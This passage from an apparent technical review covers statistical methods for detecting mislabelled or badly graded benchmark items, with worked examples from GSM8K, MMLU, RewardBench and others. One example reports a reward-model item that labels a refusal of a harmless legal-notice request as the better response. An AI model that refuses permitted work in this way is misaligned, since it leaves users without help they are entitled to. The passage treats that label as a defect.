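4. Fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, choosing the best a, b and c each time.
5. Subtract the two log-likelihoods and sort the items by the difference.

The score is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where each ℓ is an average over the models. With d = 1, the curve can only rise from c to 1. With d = 0, it can only fall from c to 0. A positive Δℓ therefore means that the best falling curve explains the results better than the best rising one. Both curves have three free parameters, so neither has an advantage in flexibility.

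For item A in the eight-model example, the rising curve has a log-likelihood of −0.30 per model. The best falling curve is a flat line at 50%, with −0.69, so Δℓ is −0.39. For item B the two values are swapped, so Δℓ is +0.39. Item C's results have no correlation with ability, but its Δℓ is −0.09 because the strongest model happened to pass it. A curve that stays near 43% and jumps just below that model's ability fits slightly better than a flat line, so with only eight models, a single result at the top can decide the sign of Δℓ.

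Δℓ is an average over models, so multiplying it by the number of models gives the total weight of evidence. For example, a RewardBench item on business etiquette in Japan has Δℓ = 0.158. The response marked as preferred says that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Over 114 models, the difference in log-likelihood is 18, which makes the results about 66 million times as probable under the falling curve. At Δℓ = 0.05 the ratio is about 300, and at 0.004 it is only 1.6. These ratios overstate the evidence because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Still, among the 874 items with a positive Δℓ, the evidence of a defect is far weaker for those just above zero than for those at the top of the list.

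Land and Bikel estimate the abilities separately from the item fits because a full four-parameter fit of their table would have about 80,000 parameters and an objective with flat regions and many local optima. Once the abilities are fixed, each item is a small, independent problem, so a computer can solve thousands in parallel. They use wide bounds of 1/15 to 15 for a and −2 to 2 for b. In two subsets, the shared a in step 2 reached the upper bound of 15, where the curve is almost a step function.

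### Why not sort by the ceiling itself?

Most estimates of d from a free four-parameter fit are close to 0 or 1. In Land and Bikel's fits, 12,357 of the 19,164 items had d above 0.999, and 151 had d below 0.001. Sorting by d would be simpler, but it would give a reviewer almost no guidance on which item to check first within either group.

The estimate of d can also depend on where the optimiser starts. One mislabelled item from RewardBench 2 had an estimate of d = 0.73, which would put it well down the list. When the researchers started the same fit from a falling curve, it converged to d = 0. Fixing d at each extreme in turn ensures that both explanations are fitted, and for this item Δℓ was positive.

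Finally, d describes where a curve would end for an arbitrarily strong model, and the panel may contain little evidence about this. For example, a free-response item might have a wrong key, so that 112 of the 114 models fail it and two mediocre models pass by luck. A falling curve fits these results well, but so does a rising curve that stays near 2% and climbs only beyond the strongest model. A free fit might give either d = 0 or d = 1, but Δℓ would be close to zero, correctly indicating that the results barely distinguish the two curves.

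This example also explains why the upper bound on b matters. Without it, a rising curve can always be fitted so that it rises only above the ability of every model in the panel, which lets it match the results of an item that strong models fail. Removing the upper bound lowered precision among the top 200 items by around 5%, while removing the lower bound made no difference. Of all the changes the researchers tried, fixing c at the chance rate did the most harm. Weak models often score far from chance on a defective item, for instance when the key is a tempting wrong answer, and a fixed c cannot represent this.

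To check the fitted curves, Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of the results, refitted everything and predicted the hidden ones. The average loss (the negative log-likelihood per result) was 0.271, compared with 0.339 for a prediction that used only each item's pass rate. The fit was worst in the subsets with the most flagged items, as expected if defects disturb the curves.

They also compared Δℓ with several simpler scores. *Overall disagreement* is the share of models that fail an item. *Top-10 disagreement* counts only the ten models with the highest ability, and a *weighted* version counts every model but gives more weight to those with higher ability. GLAD, a method for combining labels from annotators of unknown skill, estimates the annotators' ability and the items' difficulty together. The last method was a supervised classifier that used a, b, c and d as inputs. Unlike the others,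 it needs items that someone has already labelled as defective or sound.

### Statistics that need no curve

The simplest alternative is to rank items by item-rest correlation and review those with the lowest values first. This is less specific than Δℓ. Land and Bikel's filter in step 2 set aside 2,864 items with correlations of 0.2 or less, but only about 30% of these later favoured a falling curve.

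Other statistics compare items in pairs. For two items, let A be the number of models that pass both, B and C the numbers that pass only the first or only the second, and D the number that fail both. The ordinary correlation between the two columns is

φ = (AD − BC) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)).

If 40 of 100 models pass both items, 40 fail both, 10 pass only the first and 10 pass only the second, φ is 0.6. Reversing the second item's answer key changes φ to −0.6, because 10 models now pass both, 10 fail both, 40 pass only the first and 40 pass only the second.

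A drawback of φ is that it also depends on difficulty. Suppose 90% of models pass one item and 50% pass another, and every model that passes the harder one also passes the easier one. No pair with those pass rates could agree better, yet φ is only 0.33. The *tetrachoric correlation* avoids this. It assumes that each item has a hidden continuous score with a normal distribution, that a model passes when its score exceeds a threshold, and that the thresholds account for the pass rates. It then estimates the correlation between the two hidden scores. A convenient approximation is

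cos(π / (1 + √(AD/BC))).

For the counts 40, 10, 10 and 40, the approximation gives 0.81. Truong and colleagues average an item's tetrachoric correlations with all the other items and treat low averages as suspicious. With a small panel, one of the four counts is often zero, and the approximation then becomes +1 or −1, even though a single model in that cell would have changed the value.

Their second statistic, the *item Z-score*, adds up an item's covariances with the others and divides by a measure of chance variation:

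Z_j = √(M − 1) × Σ Cov(X_j, X_k) / √(Σ Var(X_j) Var(X_k)),

where M is the number of models and both sums run over all items k other than j. (In Truong and colleagues' formula the number of items takes the place of M. The ranking is the same, since this multiplies every Z by the same factor.) An item with Z below 0 gets a flag.

The sum of an item's covariances with the others is its covariance with the rest score. Z is therefore the item-rest correlation r multiplied by a factor that hardly varies from item to item, so the two statistics give almost the same ranking. With 90 models and 1,001 items that each have variance 0.2 and pairwise covariance 0.02, the factor is about 95. An item with r = −0.1 would then have Z = −9.5, even though an item unrelated to all the others has an r of −0.1 or lower about one time in six with 90 models. Z is useful for ordering items, but it can't be read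 as a number of standard deviations or used to judge how strong the evidence is.

Truong and colleagues also combine the item-total correlation with these two statistics. They rank the N items on each statistic, convert each rank r to the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(r/(N + 1)), and average the three values. An item ranked 10th, 50th and 300th of 997 would get −2.33, −1.64 and −0.52, which average −1.50. A very low rank on one statistic counts for more in this average than in a plain average of ranks. They also tried simple voting, in which an item gets a vote against it for each statistic on which its quantile is below −0.5, which covers the lowest 31% of items.

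The *signed isotonic R²* of Hardy and colleagues measures how well one item predicts another through a curve that never changes direction. For each ordered pair of items, the method

- fits the best non-decreasing function and the best non-increasing function of the first item's results to the second item's results
- keeps the better of the two and computes the share of variance it explains
- makes that share negative if the non-increasing function won.

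An item's score is the average of its pair values over all its partners, and reviewers start with the lowest-scoring items. The method also works for graded or continuous scores. For passes and fails, the pair value simplifies to φ² with the sign of φ, so the pair with φ = 0.6 gets 0.36 and its reversed version gets −0.36.

Squaring each φ while keeping its sign reduces the influence of weak relationships. This can matter in a benchmark like the earlier one, with 10 chemistry and 90 programming items. Suppose a chemistry item has φ = 0.6 with each of the other nine and φ = −0.1 with each programming item. Its average φ is −0.04, which makes it look defective, but its average signed square is +0.02. Squaring would not protect every minority subject, since the average would turn negative again with many more programming items or a sufficiently stronger negative relationship between the subjects.

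Pairwise methods take a lot of computation on large benchmarks, since 14,000 items form 196 million ordered pairs. Hardy and colleagues suggest comparing each item with a fixed number of others, chosen at random or by difficulty. On the three benchmarks they tested, the tetrachoric correlations took 8 to 191 seconds to compute, and all their other pairwise statistics together took 4 to 22 seconds.

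### Six models with 20 answers each

All of these methods use one result per model and item. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead asks a few models the same question many times. Its method, BSDProbe, takes six models, such as the Qwen3 series from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and orders them from least to most accurate on the benchmark. It collects 20 answers to each question from each model, then tests whether the chance of a correct answer ever falls from one model to the next.

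One GSM8K item asks how many reports Vince staples between 8:00 AM and 11:00 PM at a rate of 30 every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 1,800, but the answer key has 360, which would be right if he stopped at 11:00 AM. Six models, ordered from weakest to strongest, had 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 of their 20 answers marked correct.

The test first finds the non-decreasing sequence that best fits these counts. Whenever a count is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no decrease remains. Here 19 and 3 become 11 and 11. The zeros that follow lower that average to 4.4, which is below the first count of 6, so all six models merge into one group with 28 correct answers out of 120, or 23%.

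The test statistic is twice the log-likelihood lost by insisting on a non-decreasing sequence:

D = 2[ℓ(observed shares) − ℓ(non-decreasing fit)].

For this item the two log-likelihoods are −24.6 and −65.2, so D = 81.1. If the counts never decrease, D is 0.

A sound item can produce a small positive D by chance. To judge whether a D is too large to put down to chance, the researchers simulated 200,000 sets of counts from each of 217 non-decreasing profiles of pass rates, some flat, some sloping and some stepped. For each profile, they calculated the share of simulations with a D at least as high as the item's. The item's score is the largest of these shares, and items scoring 0.05 or less are flagged. The stapling item has the lowest possible score, 1 in 200,001.

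The 5% limit applies to each item separately. On the 14,042 items of MMLU, it would permit about 700 false flags even if the six models were in the right order for every question. The test also treats that order as certain, though it may not be. On MATH, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranked above the 32-billion one by 0.02 percentage points, or about one problem in 5,000.

Asking each model more often makes its pass rate on an item more precise, but as Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated queries to one model are not new independent test takers. If one of the six models is weak at a topic, 20 answers will confirm that weakness, and a sound item may still be flagged because of it. The choice of models affects how many items are flagged. Hu and colleagues flagged 3.8% of GSM8K items with six Qwen2.5 models and 28.1% with a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models.

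### Review, correct and refit

Hardy and colleagues describe the rest of the work as a loop of scoring the items, reviewing the k most suspicious, correcting or removing any that are defective, and scoring the models again. Tied items never enter the fit, so they need a separate check, as do the items that every model fails. In one of Land and Bikel's tied items, the two candidate answers were Go functions with the same loop, so neither was better.

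Language models can prepare much of the review. Truong and colleagues had one examine each flagged question and write a short justification, which an expert then checked. Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 up to three justifications from strong models that agreed with the answer key and up to three from strong models that preferred the leading alternative. They then had it classify the question as mislabelled, correct, subjective or unsure. They used these verdicts to test their method, but human reviewers could work from the same justifications.

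How to handle a confirmed defect depends on its type and the available records. If a two-option item has the wrong key, the maintainer can correct its scores by swapping the zeros and ones in its column. With four options, the maintainer needs the original answers, because a 0 does not show which of the other three options a model chose. After repairing a grader, the maintainer should rerun it on every item it marks, since the same fault may have affected items that nobody flagged. If a question is ambiguous, the maintainer has to rewrite it and have the models answer it again. If that is too expensive, the maintainer can remove the question.

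Refitting matters because each correction changes the models' scores, and those scores determine which other items look suspicious. New models are another reason to refit. Hofmann and colleagues observe that items no model in the panel can solve all receive the same maximum difficulty, and a stronger model may be the first to separate them. That model's results could also show whether an item that today's best models fail is merely hard rather than defective.

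## Tests against items with known or assigned defect labels

A reviewer who checks only the top items in a ranked list learns which of those are defective but nothing about the rest. To measure how many defects a ranking misses, researchers need every item labeled as defective or sound. The results depend heavily on who assigned the labels.

Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, describe three ways to obtain defect labels. Researchers can corrupt a trusted data set at random, compare one annotator's work with the version several annotators agreed on, or use a data set that someone has since corrected by hand. Studies of AI benchmarks have also used language models to judge the items.

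### Labels flipped on purpose

In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested their item response model on simple classifiers. Each item was a point or image from one of two classes, such as handwritten 3s and 5s. They trained 12 classifiers, three of which ignored the input, and then flipped the labels of a random 20% of the test items. They fitted the item response model to the probability that each classifier gave to each item's labelled class.

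Most items with negative discrimination had flipped labels. When no labels were flipped, no item had negative discrimination. When the researchers held discrimination fixed, the mislabelled items had high estimated difficulty instead. The classifiers' estimated abilities barely changed until half the test labels were wrong, which fits the earlier example of reversed keys.

This was an easy test. With two classes, a flipped label reverses the scoring completely. Random flips also differ from human mistakes, which depend on the true label, and Klie and colleagues warn that random errors are often easier to spot. A random flip is as likely to affect a clearly written 3 as a scrawled one, while a human mistake would usually be on the scrawl.

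The method also needed training data with very few wrong labels, because classifiers that learn from wrong labels have less reliable ability estimates and errors in the test set become harder to find. A similar problem could arise with language models if their training data includes a benchmark's wrong answer keys.

### GSM8K questions labelled by hand

Truong and colleagues tested their three statistics (the item-total correlation, the average tetrachoric correlation and the item Z-score) using the results of 90 models on 997 GSM8K questions. Of these questions, 88 (about one in 11) were labeled "invalid".

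Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) produced the labels for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by giving each question to several frontier models and inspecting by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer key for only one. The test therefore mainly shows how well the statistics find ambiguous or contradictory questions. A wrong key makes a question's response curve fall as ability rises, but ambiguity or contradiction may not.

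The measure was *sensitivity*, the share of the 88 labelled questions that a reviewer finds by checking the k most suspicious questions. If the top 50 contained 30 of them, sensitivity would be 34%. Fifty questions picked at random would contain four or five of them.

The two baselines were the variance of the models' results and Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among raters. For a single item's passes and fails, the variance and the share of model pairs that agree both depend only on the pass rate, so neither distinguishes items A, B and C from the eight-model example, which all have a pass rate of 50%.

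All three statistics clearly outperformed both baselines. Truong and colleagues' curves rise steeply at first, then flatten because each statistic ranks some of the invalid questions far down the list.

The voting rules show that the three statistics miss different questions. Questions that all three flagged were the most likely to be invalid, but questions that at least one flagged included more of the 88. A majority vote fell in between on both measures. Since the Z-score and the item-total correlation rank items almost identically, most of the disagreement is probably between those two and the tetrachoric correlation. A reviewer with little time could start with the questions that all three flag.

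The labels are incomplete. Nobody inspected questions on which every frontier model agreed with a wrong key, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as a lower bound. Statistics that rely on disagreement would probably miss the same questions, so their sensitivity to all wrong keys and ambiguities is likely lower than the curves suggest.

The labels don't cover faulty grading, which biases the test in the other direction. When a statistic ranks the popsicle question near the top, the test counts a real defect as a false alarm. About 28 of the first 100 questions had grading faults in the check described earlier. Truong and colleagues call the labels a "biased subset" of the invalid questions, and their expert review later found 16 more invalid questions.

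### How far down the list is a defective item?

Hardy and colleagues scored a larger set of statistics by *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a statistic ranks a randomly chosen defective item above a randomly chosen sound one. A random order has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

They used GSM8K and two sets of MMLU questions. HS Math has about 270 high-school mathematics questions, and MMLU-5 has 565 questions from five other subjects. The table shows some of the results.

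| Statistic | HS Math | GSM8K | MMLU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average φ | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Item Z-score | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Two-parameter discrimination, a | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| Two-parameter difficulty, b | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

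A reviewer can read 1 − AUC as the average share of sound items that rank ahead of a defective one. If 250 of the HS Math questions are sound, a defective question would have an average of 0.289 × 250 ≈ 72 sound ones ahead of it when the questions are sorted by two-parameter discrimination, and 23 when they are sorted by signed isotonic R².

The choice of statistic hardly matters on GSM8K. Apart from difficulty, the statistics in the table differ by at most 0.003, which would move an average defective question by about three places. On MMLU-5, the ordinary item-rest correlation did slightly better than signed isotonic R². The evidence for preferring signed isotonic R² therefore comes mainly from HS Math, the smallest of the three sets. Two-parameter discrimination may also be better than its HS Math result suggests, because it ranked third among more than 100 statistics when Hardy and colleagues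 repeated the comparison on random subsets of 50 models and 200 items.

Difficulty was the weakest statistic in the table on all three benchmarks. Questions that many models fail are more likely to be defective, but knowing which models fail them is more informative.

AUC measures ranking quality over the whole list, but most reviewers check only the top. If 50 of 1,000 items are defective, one ranking might put 40 of the defective items first and the other 10 last. Another might put 190 sound items first, then all 50 defective ones. Both have an AUC of 0.80, but a reviewer with time for 40 items would find 40 defects with the first ranking and none with the second.

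The labels combine those of Vendrow and colleagues with those of Truong and colleagues, whose experts reviewed the 50 questions per benchmark with the lowest tetrachoric correlations. This selection could favour the tetrachoric correlation and similar statistics, because defective questions that nobody reviewed count as sound.

This bias does not seem to fully explain the results. If all the defective MMLU-5 questions were among the 50 lowest, at least 515 sound questions would rank as less suspect than any of them, and the tetrachoric correlation's AUC would be at least 0.91. The reported value is 0.866, so either some questions labelled defective were outside the 50 lowest, or Hardy and colleagues obtained a different ranking from the same statistic.

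### Labels assigned by GPT-5.4

Land and Bikel had too many items for a full human review, so they used the GPT-5.4 verdicts described earlier as labels. For GPQA Diamond, whose questions are hard for non-experts to judge, they instead treated every answer key as correct, so any flagged GPQA item counts as a false alarm.

They compared the rankings by precision and by *average precision*, which is the mean, over all defective items, of the precision in the list down to and including each one. If a list has three defective items, in positions 1, 2 and 5, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. Unlike precision at 200, average precision penalises a ranking for defects that appear far down the list.

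| Ranking | Average precision | Precision at 100 | Precision at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling against rising curve, Δℓ | 0.843 | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Top-10 disagreement | 0.761 | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Supervised classifier using a, b, c and d | 0.717 | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Low ceiling, d | 0.703 | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 0.694 | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Low two-parameter discrimination, a | 0.642 | 95.0% | 72.5% |
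| GLAD | 0.622 | 94.0% | 81.5% |
| Overall disagreement | 0.533 | 80.0% | 73.5% |

These figures leave out the items that GPT-5.4 classified as subjective, so they measure how well each ranking separates wrong labels from correct ones. In practice, a reviewer's list would also contain the subjective items.

Δℓ had the highest average precision and precision at 200, and tied for the highest precision at 100. Of the first 100 items it ranked, 98 were mislabelled, as were 92 of the next 100. For two-parameter discrimination, the counts were 95 and 50. A reviewer who can check only 100 items would therefore find nearly as many mislabelled items using the standard two-parameter fit.

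Top-10 disagreement also performed nearly as well as Δℓ. Its top 200 items included 183 mislabelled ones, compared with 190 for Δℓ. When subjective items were also counted as defects, average precision was 0.738 for top-10 disagreement and 0.762 for Δℓ. Most of the information evidently comes from the strongest models' disagreement with the answer key, and the curves add a modest improvement.

The lead at 200 may also be slightly overstated. Land and Bikel evaluated several settings for the fit on the same labels, and their default parameter limits gave the best precision at 200. Without the filter that removes badly behaved items before abilities are estimated, precision at 200 was 92%, almost the same as for top-10 disagreement. A test on a new set of labelled benchmarks would show how much of the lead remains.

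Most of the evidence concerns judgements of which response is better. GPQA and the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH supplied a third of the fitted items but only 32 of the 874 with a positive Δℓ, so the overall precision is weak evidence of the precision on ordinary questions with a single correct answer. RM-Bench supplied 596 of the 874. It makes several items from each pair of responses by varying their style, so one wrong label can appear in many items, and the 874 flags represent fewer separate errors.

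### An estimate of recall

*Recall* is the share of all defective items that a method flags, which is the same as sensitivity when the reviewer checks every flagged item. Land and Bikel do not report it, but their figures allow an estimate. If an item gets a flag whenever Δℓ is above zero, 874 of the 19,164 fitted items are flagged, and GPT-5.4 judged 81% of those mislabelled or subjective. Of the other 18,290 items, it judged 3% mislabelled or subjective. Counting both kinds as defects gives

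- flagged defects: 0.81 × 874 ≈ 708
- unflagged defects: 0.03 × 18,290 ≈ 549
- recall: 708 / (708 + 549) ≈ 56%.

The flags cover less than 5% of the items but a little over half of the labelled defects. An item picked at random would have a defect about 7% of the time.

The recall estimate is sensitive to rounding because the unflagged group is large. A reported 3% could be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%, which means 457 to 640 unflagged defects and a recall of 61% to 53%. Rounding in the 81% makes almost no difference.

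Labelling errors could matter more. If GPT-5.4 wrongly called 1% of the unflagged items defective, about 183 of the 549 would not be real defects, and recall would be 66%. If it instead missed 183 real defects, recall would be 49%. Experts could narrow this range by checking a random sample of unflagged items. If they checked 1,000 items and the true defect rate were near 3%, the margin of error on that rate would be about one percentage point.

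Land and Bikel found that items with no single best answer were concentrated towards the end of the flagged list, so recall is probably higher for outright wrong keys than for subjective items. The recall estimate also leaves out items that were not in the fit, including the 27 on which all the generative models disagreed with the key.

Precision also falls further down the list. With subjective items counted as defects, 405 of the first 437 flagged items were defective (92.7%), compared with about 303 of the remaining 437 (69%). A reviewer who stopped halfway would find about 32% of all labelled defects, and one who reviewed the whole list would find 56%.

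### When the labeller makes the same mistakes

GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models in the panel, and the justifications it read came from other strong models. If the strongest models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key, and the item will get a high Δℓ. If GPT-5.4 then labels the item as wrong, because it shares the misconception or accepts the other models' arguments, the test counts a false alarm as a success.

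Suppose 10 of the 190 apparent successes in the top 200 were of this kind. Measured precision would still be 95%, but true precision would be 90%. The comparison between methods could also be biased, since such items would rank highest under the methods that give the most weight to strong models. This would inflate the measured precision of Δℓ and top-10 disagreement more than that of overall disagreement, which counts every model equally.

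Land and Bikel checked part of this problem by removing GPT-5.4 from the panel and repeating the whole fit. The new ranking correlated at 0.999 with the old one, and precision at 100 stayed at 98%. For top-10 disagreement, where GPT-5.4 can be one of only ten votes, precision at 100 fell from 89% to 87%.

The ranking therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's own answers, which is unsurprising for one model among 114. But GPT-5.4 still supplied the labels, and the other strong models remained in the panel. As Land and Bikel acknowledge, the check cannot rule out errors that the whole panel shares. They also read the items with the highest Δℓ and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a key correct when "subjective" would have been more accurate. If subjective items count as defects, that mistake lowers measured precision, so label errors can make precision look either too high or too low.

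## What reviewers found in flagged items

A maintainer can have people review only the flagged items instead of labelling the whole benchmark. This measures precision, the share of flagged items that are defective, but not how many defective items were not flagged.

### Fifty questions from each of nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues had reviewers read 450 questions, the 50 with the lowest average tetrachoric correlation in each of nine benchmarks.

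| Benchmark | Questions | Share reviewed | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 997 | 5% | A psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 271 | 18% | The same psychologist |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 5,693 | 0.9% | One of the benchmark's authors |
| ThaiExam (Thai school and investment exams) | 560 | 9% | A native Thai speaker |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 998 | 5% | Two licensed medical professionals |
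| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 20% | The same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 19% | The same two professionals |
| OpenBookQA (common-sense science) | 500 | 10% | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 565 | 9% | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |

On the benchmark with the best result, reviewers found defects in 42 of the 50 flagged questions, a precision of 84%. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but the paper reports "up to 84%". A maintainer should therefore not expect that figure on a new benchmark.

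Reviewers found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed, so precision on GSM8K was at least 32%. In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues reported 24 such questions. The list of flagged questions may have changed between versions, or the reviewers may have read the same questions more strictly. The draft also says that the invited experts who judged the flags are among the paper's authors, so they had a stake in the method.

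### Broken questions and wrong keys

Some of the confirmed errors are arithmetic mistakes. In one GSM8K question, four girls raise money for a carnival. Alexandra raises $430, and Kim raises $320 more than Alexandra. Sarah raises $300, and Maryam raises $400 more than Sarah. The total is 430 + 750 + 300 + 700 = $2,180, but the answer key has $2,280 because whoever wrote it added 400 for Sarah instead of 300. A model can pass this question only by making the same mistake or by having seen the key.

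Other answer keys use a doubtful method. In one GSM8K question, a car costs $20,000 in 2007 and loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year". The key subtracts 21% of the original price three times and gets $7,400 for 2010. Taking 21% off the remaining value each year gives $9,861. The reviewer marked the key wrong and found the same confusion between linear and compound change in many other GSM8K answers. Accountants do use straight-line depreciation, though, so another reviewer might have called the question ambiguous.

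Many defects arose when someone moved a question from its source into a benchmark. An econometrics question in MMLU begins by referring to "question 21", which the model never sees. In a chemistry question, a line of explanation occupies the first answer slot and pushes the real options down by one. The key still points to the second slot, which now holds 72.0 seconds instead of the correct 56.6 seconds. Some MMLU questions had five options in the source, and the cut to four removed the right one. Software that read ThaiExam questions from scanned pages confused the Thai numeral seven with the similar-looking three. In one question that asks how many nouns a passage contains, the correct option should be seven but now reads three.

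The medical reviewers found questions that refer to missing photographs and charts, and others that leave out the facts needed to choose between two diagnoses. Some answer keys were wrong. One MedQA question asks where a thyroid tumour is most likely to spread first, and the key gives the inferior thyroid arteries. Truong and colleagues explain in the draft that the tumour would not spread through the arteries that supply the organ, and that the cervical lymph nodes are the best of the four options. Clinical-knowledge questions about the "second most common" cause of something often had no fixed answer, because the ranking varies with place and year.

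The clearest case of a question that rewards weaker models came from AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse or defuse harmful requests. Some of its prompts are in heavy dialect. One asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" in the technology business, where "bird" is slang for a woman. A model that knows the slang may write the stereotype, while one that doesn't gets a better grade for writing about an actual bird who is an entrepreneur. On another AIR-Bench question, about a Mumbai restaurant that wants to keep its accounts digitally, the grader passed any answer that advised consulting a professional, whatever else it contained.

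The reviewers also counted some questions as invalid although their keys are defensible. An MMLU question asks for a factorisation of 36 − 9x². Three of the four options multiply out correctly, and the key is the fully factored one, 9(2 − x)(2 + x). The psychologist objected that the question never asks for a full factorisation, but most mathematics teachers would choose the same answer. A question on US foreign policy asks what the "American multiplication table" meant. The key, population growth, matches how a congressman used the phrase in 1846. The reviewers rejected the question because few people could know this without the textbook it came from. In a ThaiExam question, a doctor hurrying to an emergency hears the national anthem, during which people are expected to stand still. The answer marked correct is to run by a route where nobody will see. The native speaker considered the direct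 route morally better and attributed the key to the exam's emphasis on outward conformity.

### The popsicle question

In the earlier popsicle question, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. He pays $5 + $2 = $7, which matches the answer key. The only fault is that the grader rejected "$7.00".

The grader took the last number in a model's response and compared its written form with the key. In Truong and colleagues' tests, "15.0" did not match "15", and "3 PM" did not match "15:00". The last number is also sometimes not the answer. If a model ended with "He paid $7 for all 24 treats", this grader would take 24 as the model's answer.

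When the arithmetic is this easy, the item's scores mostly reflect how each model writes dollar amounts. A reviewer has to read several responses, including some marked wrong, and check whether they are right to discover this.

The fix is to compare numbers by value, so that 7.00 equals 7. This helps grade every question with a numerical answer, whereas correcting the answer key for the carnival question helps with only that question.

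### A language model as first reviewer

Reading responses is slow, so Truong and colleagues had a language model review each question before the experts did. They gave it the question, the answer key and several models' responses, and asked it to classify the question as valid, ambiguous, wrongly keyed or wrongly graded.

The researchers tested whether OpenAI's o1 could identify invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, whether or not a statistic had flagged them. About 30 were invalid, 28 because of faulty grading, one because it was ambiguous and one because its answer key was wrong. The researchers report that o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision, and the Stanford AI Lab presents this in its summary as a practical path towards semi-automated validation.

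The 98% is probably the share of all 100 questions on which o1 and the human inspection agreed. It cannot be precision in the usual sense if only 30 questions were invalid, because precision would be 100% with no false alarms and at most 30/31, or 96.8%, with any. Two disagreements would leave precision somewhere between 94% (two false alarms) and 100% (two missed defects), so o1 did well on either reading.

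But o1 did well on grading faults, which are easy to find because the model only has to recognize that answers such as "$7.00" and "$7" mean the same thing. The sample had only one wrong key and one ambiguous question, so the test gives almost no evidence of how well o1 finds those defects. Truong and colleagues recommend the model for them only where frontier models already score close to 100%. On harder material, a judge that cannot solve the problem has no firm basis for overruling the key.

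If the same 100 questions are typical, about 300 of the 997 GSM8K questions were invalid under that grader. The review of 50 flagged questions could have found at most about a sixth of them.

### 522 items read by hand

Land and Bikel note that Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues had already used the ceiling d in 2021 to score whether an item can be solved at all, and to filter out those that can't. Hofmann and colleagues later found wrong labels among items with low discrimination. Land and Bikel read every item with Δℓ above 0.05 except those from GPQA Diamond, which needs subject experts to review.

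| Benchmark | Items read |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, multiple choice | 3 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 16 |
| JudgeBench | 12 |
| RewardBench | 54 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63 |
| RM-Bench | 374 |

They describe the causes of the errors but give no overall count of their own verdicts, so the 95% precision of their top 200 still depends on GPT-5.4's labels. Their descriptions do show that all 19 flagged items from GSM8K and MATH are defective. Two of the three GSM8K items have wrong keys, and the third is the ambiguous carriage question. All 16 MATH items offer the same answer twice in different notation, such as "20" and "20%". Of the 20 items from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, about half have wrong labels, and the rest are a mixture of correct labels and matters of taste.

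The most common cause of a wrong label was a mechanical rule for choosing the better response. RM-Bench shows how such a rule can fail. It used GPT-4o to write a good answer to each chat request, then produced a worse version by inserting factual errors. It rendered both in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The "hard" setting pairs a concise good answer with a formatted bad one to test whether a reward model scores style above substance.

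Some of the concise versions no longer answer the request. For example, one user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response marked better restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the one marked worse is a working program. In the hard chat setting, 32% of the fitted items had a positive Δℓ, compared with 13% in the normal setting and 15% in the easy one. Hard chat items also make up 15 of the 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the key.

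Land and Bikel found enough short answers with no program in them to treat the setting itself as a source of errors. When the short answer is usable and has no mistakes, a benchmark designer could fairly argue that it should beat a long answer with a mistake, and that strong models fail these items because they are swayed by length.

RewardBench has comparable rules:

- For ordinary chat requests, its makers picked two models with very different win rates on an earlier benchmark, AlpacaEval, and marked the stronger model's response as better. Asked to play a climber on the summit of Everest, the stronger model began by explaining that an AI has no emotions. The weaker model played the part.
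- In one adversarial set, the worse response is a reply to a slightly different instruction. A user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The supposedly worse reply seems to have been written for a question about warping, but it covers glue, bed temperature and levelling. The preferred one advises using "a smooth printing surface".
- For a set of harder requests, GPT-4's scores decided the label. Land and Bikel's review included 8 of those 45 items (18%), against 4.0% to 6.7% in the adversarial sets. They attribute the excess to GPT-4's liking for long answers.

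A harmless request can get a wrong safety label when the grading rule treats refusal as the better response. In one example, a user wants help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The response labelled as preferred declines, while the other provides a template with a note that it is not a lawyer's advice and a recommendation to consult one.

### One wrong key in two benchmarks

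Errors also pass from one benchmark to the next. Land and Bikel traced one to a calculus problem in SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems. In the problem, a hawk flying at 180 metres drops its prey, which falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. The task is to find the length of the prey's path to the ground.

The prey lands where y = 0, at x = 90. The slope of the curve is −2x/45, so the length is

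L = ∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + (2x/45)²) dx = (45/4)[4√17 + ln(4 + √17)] ≈ 209.1 metres.

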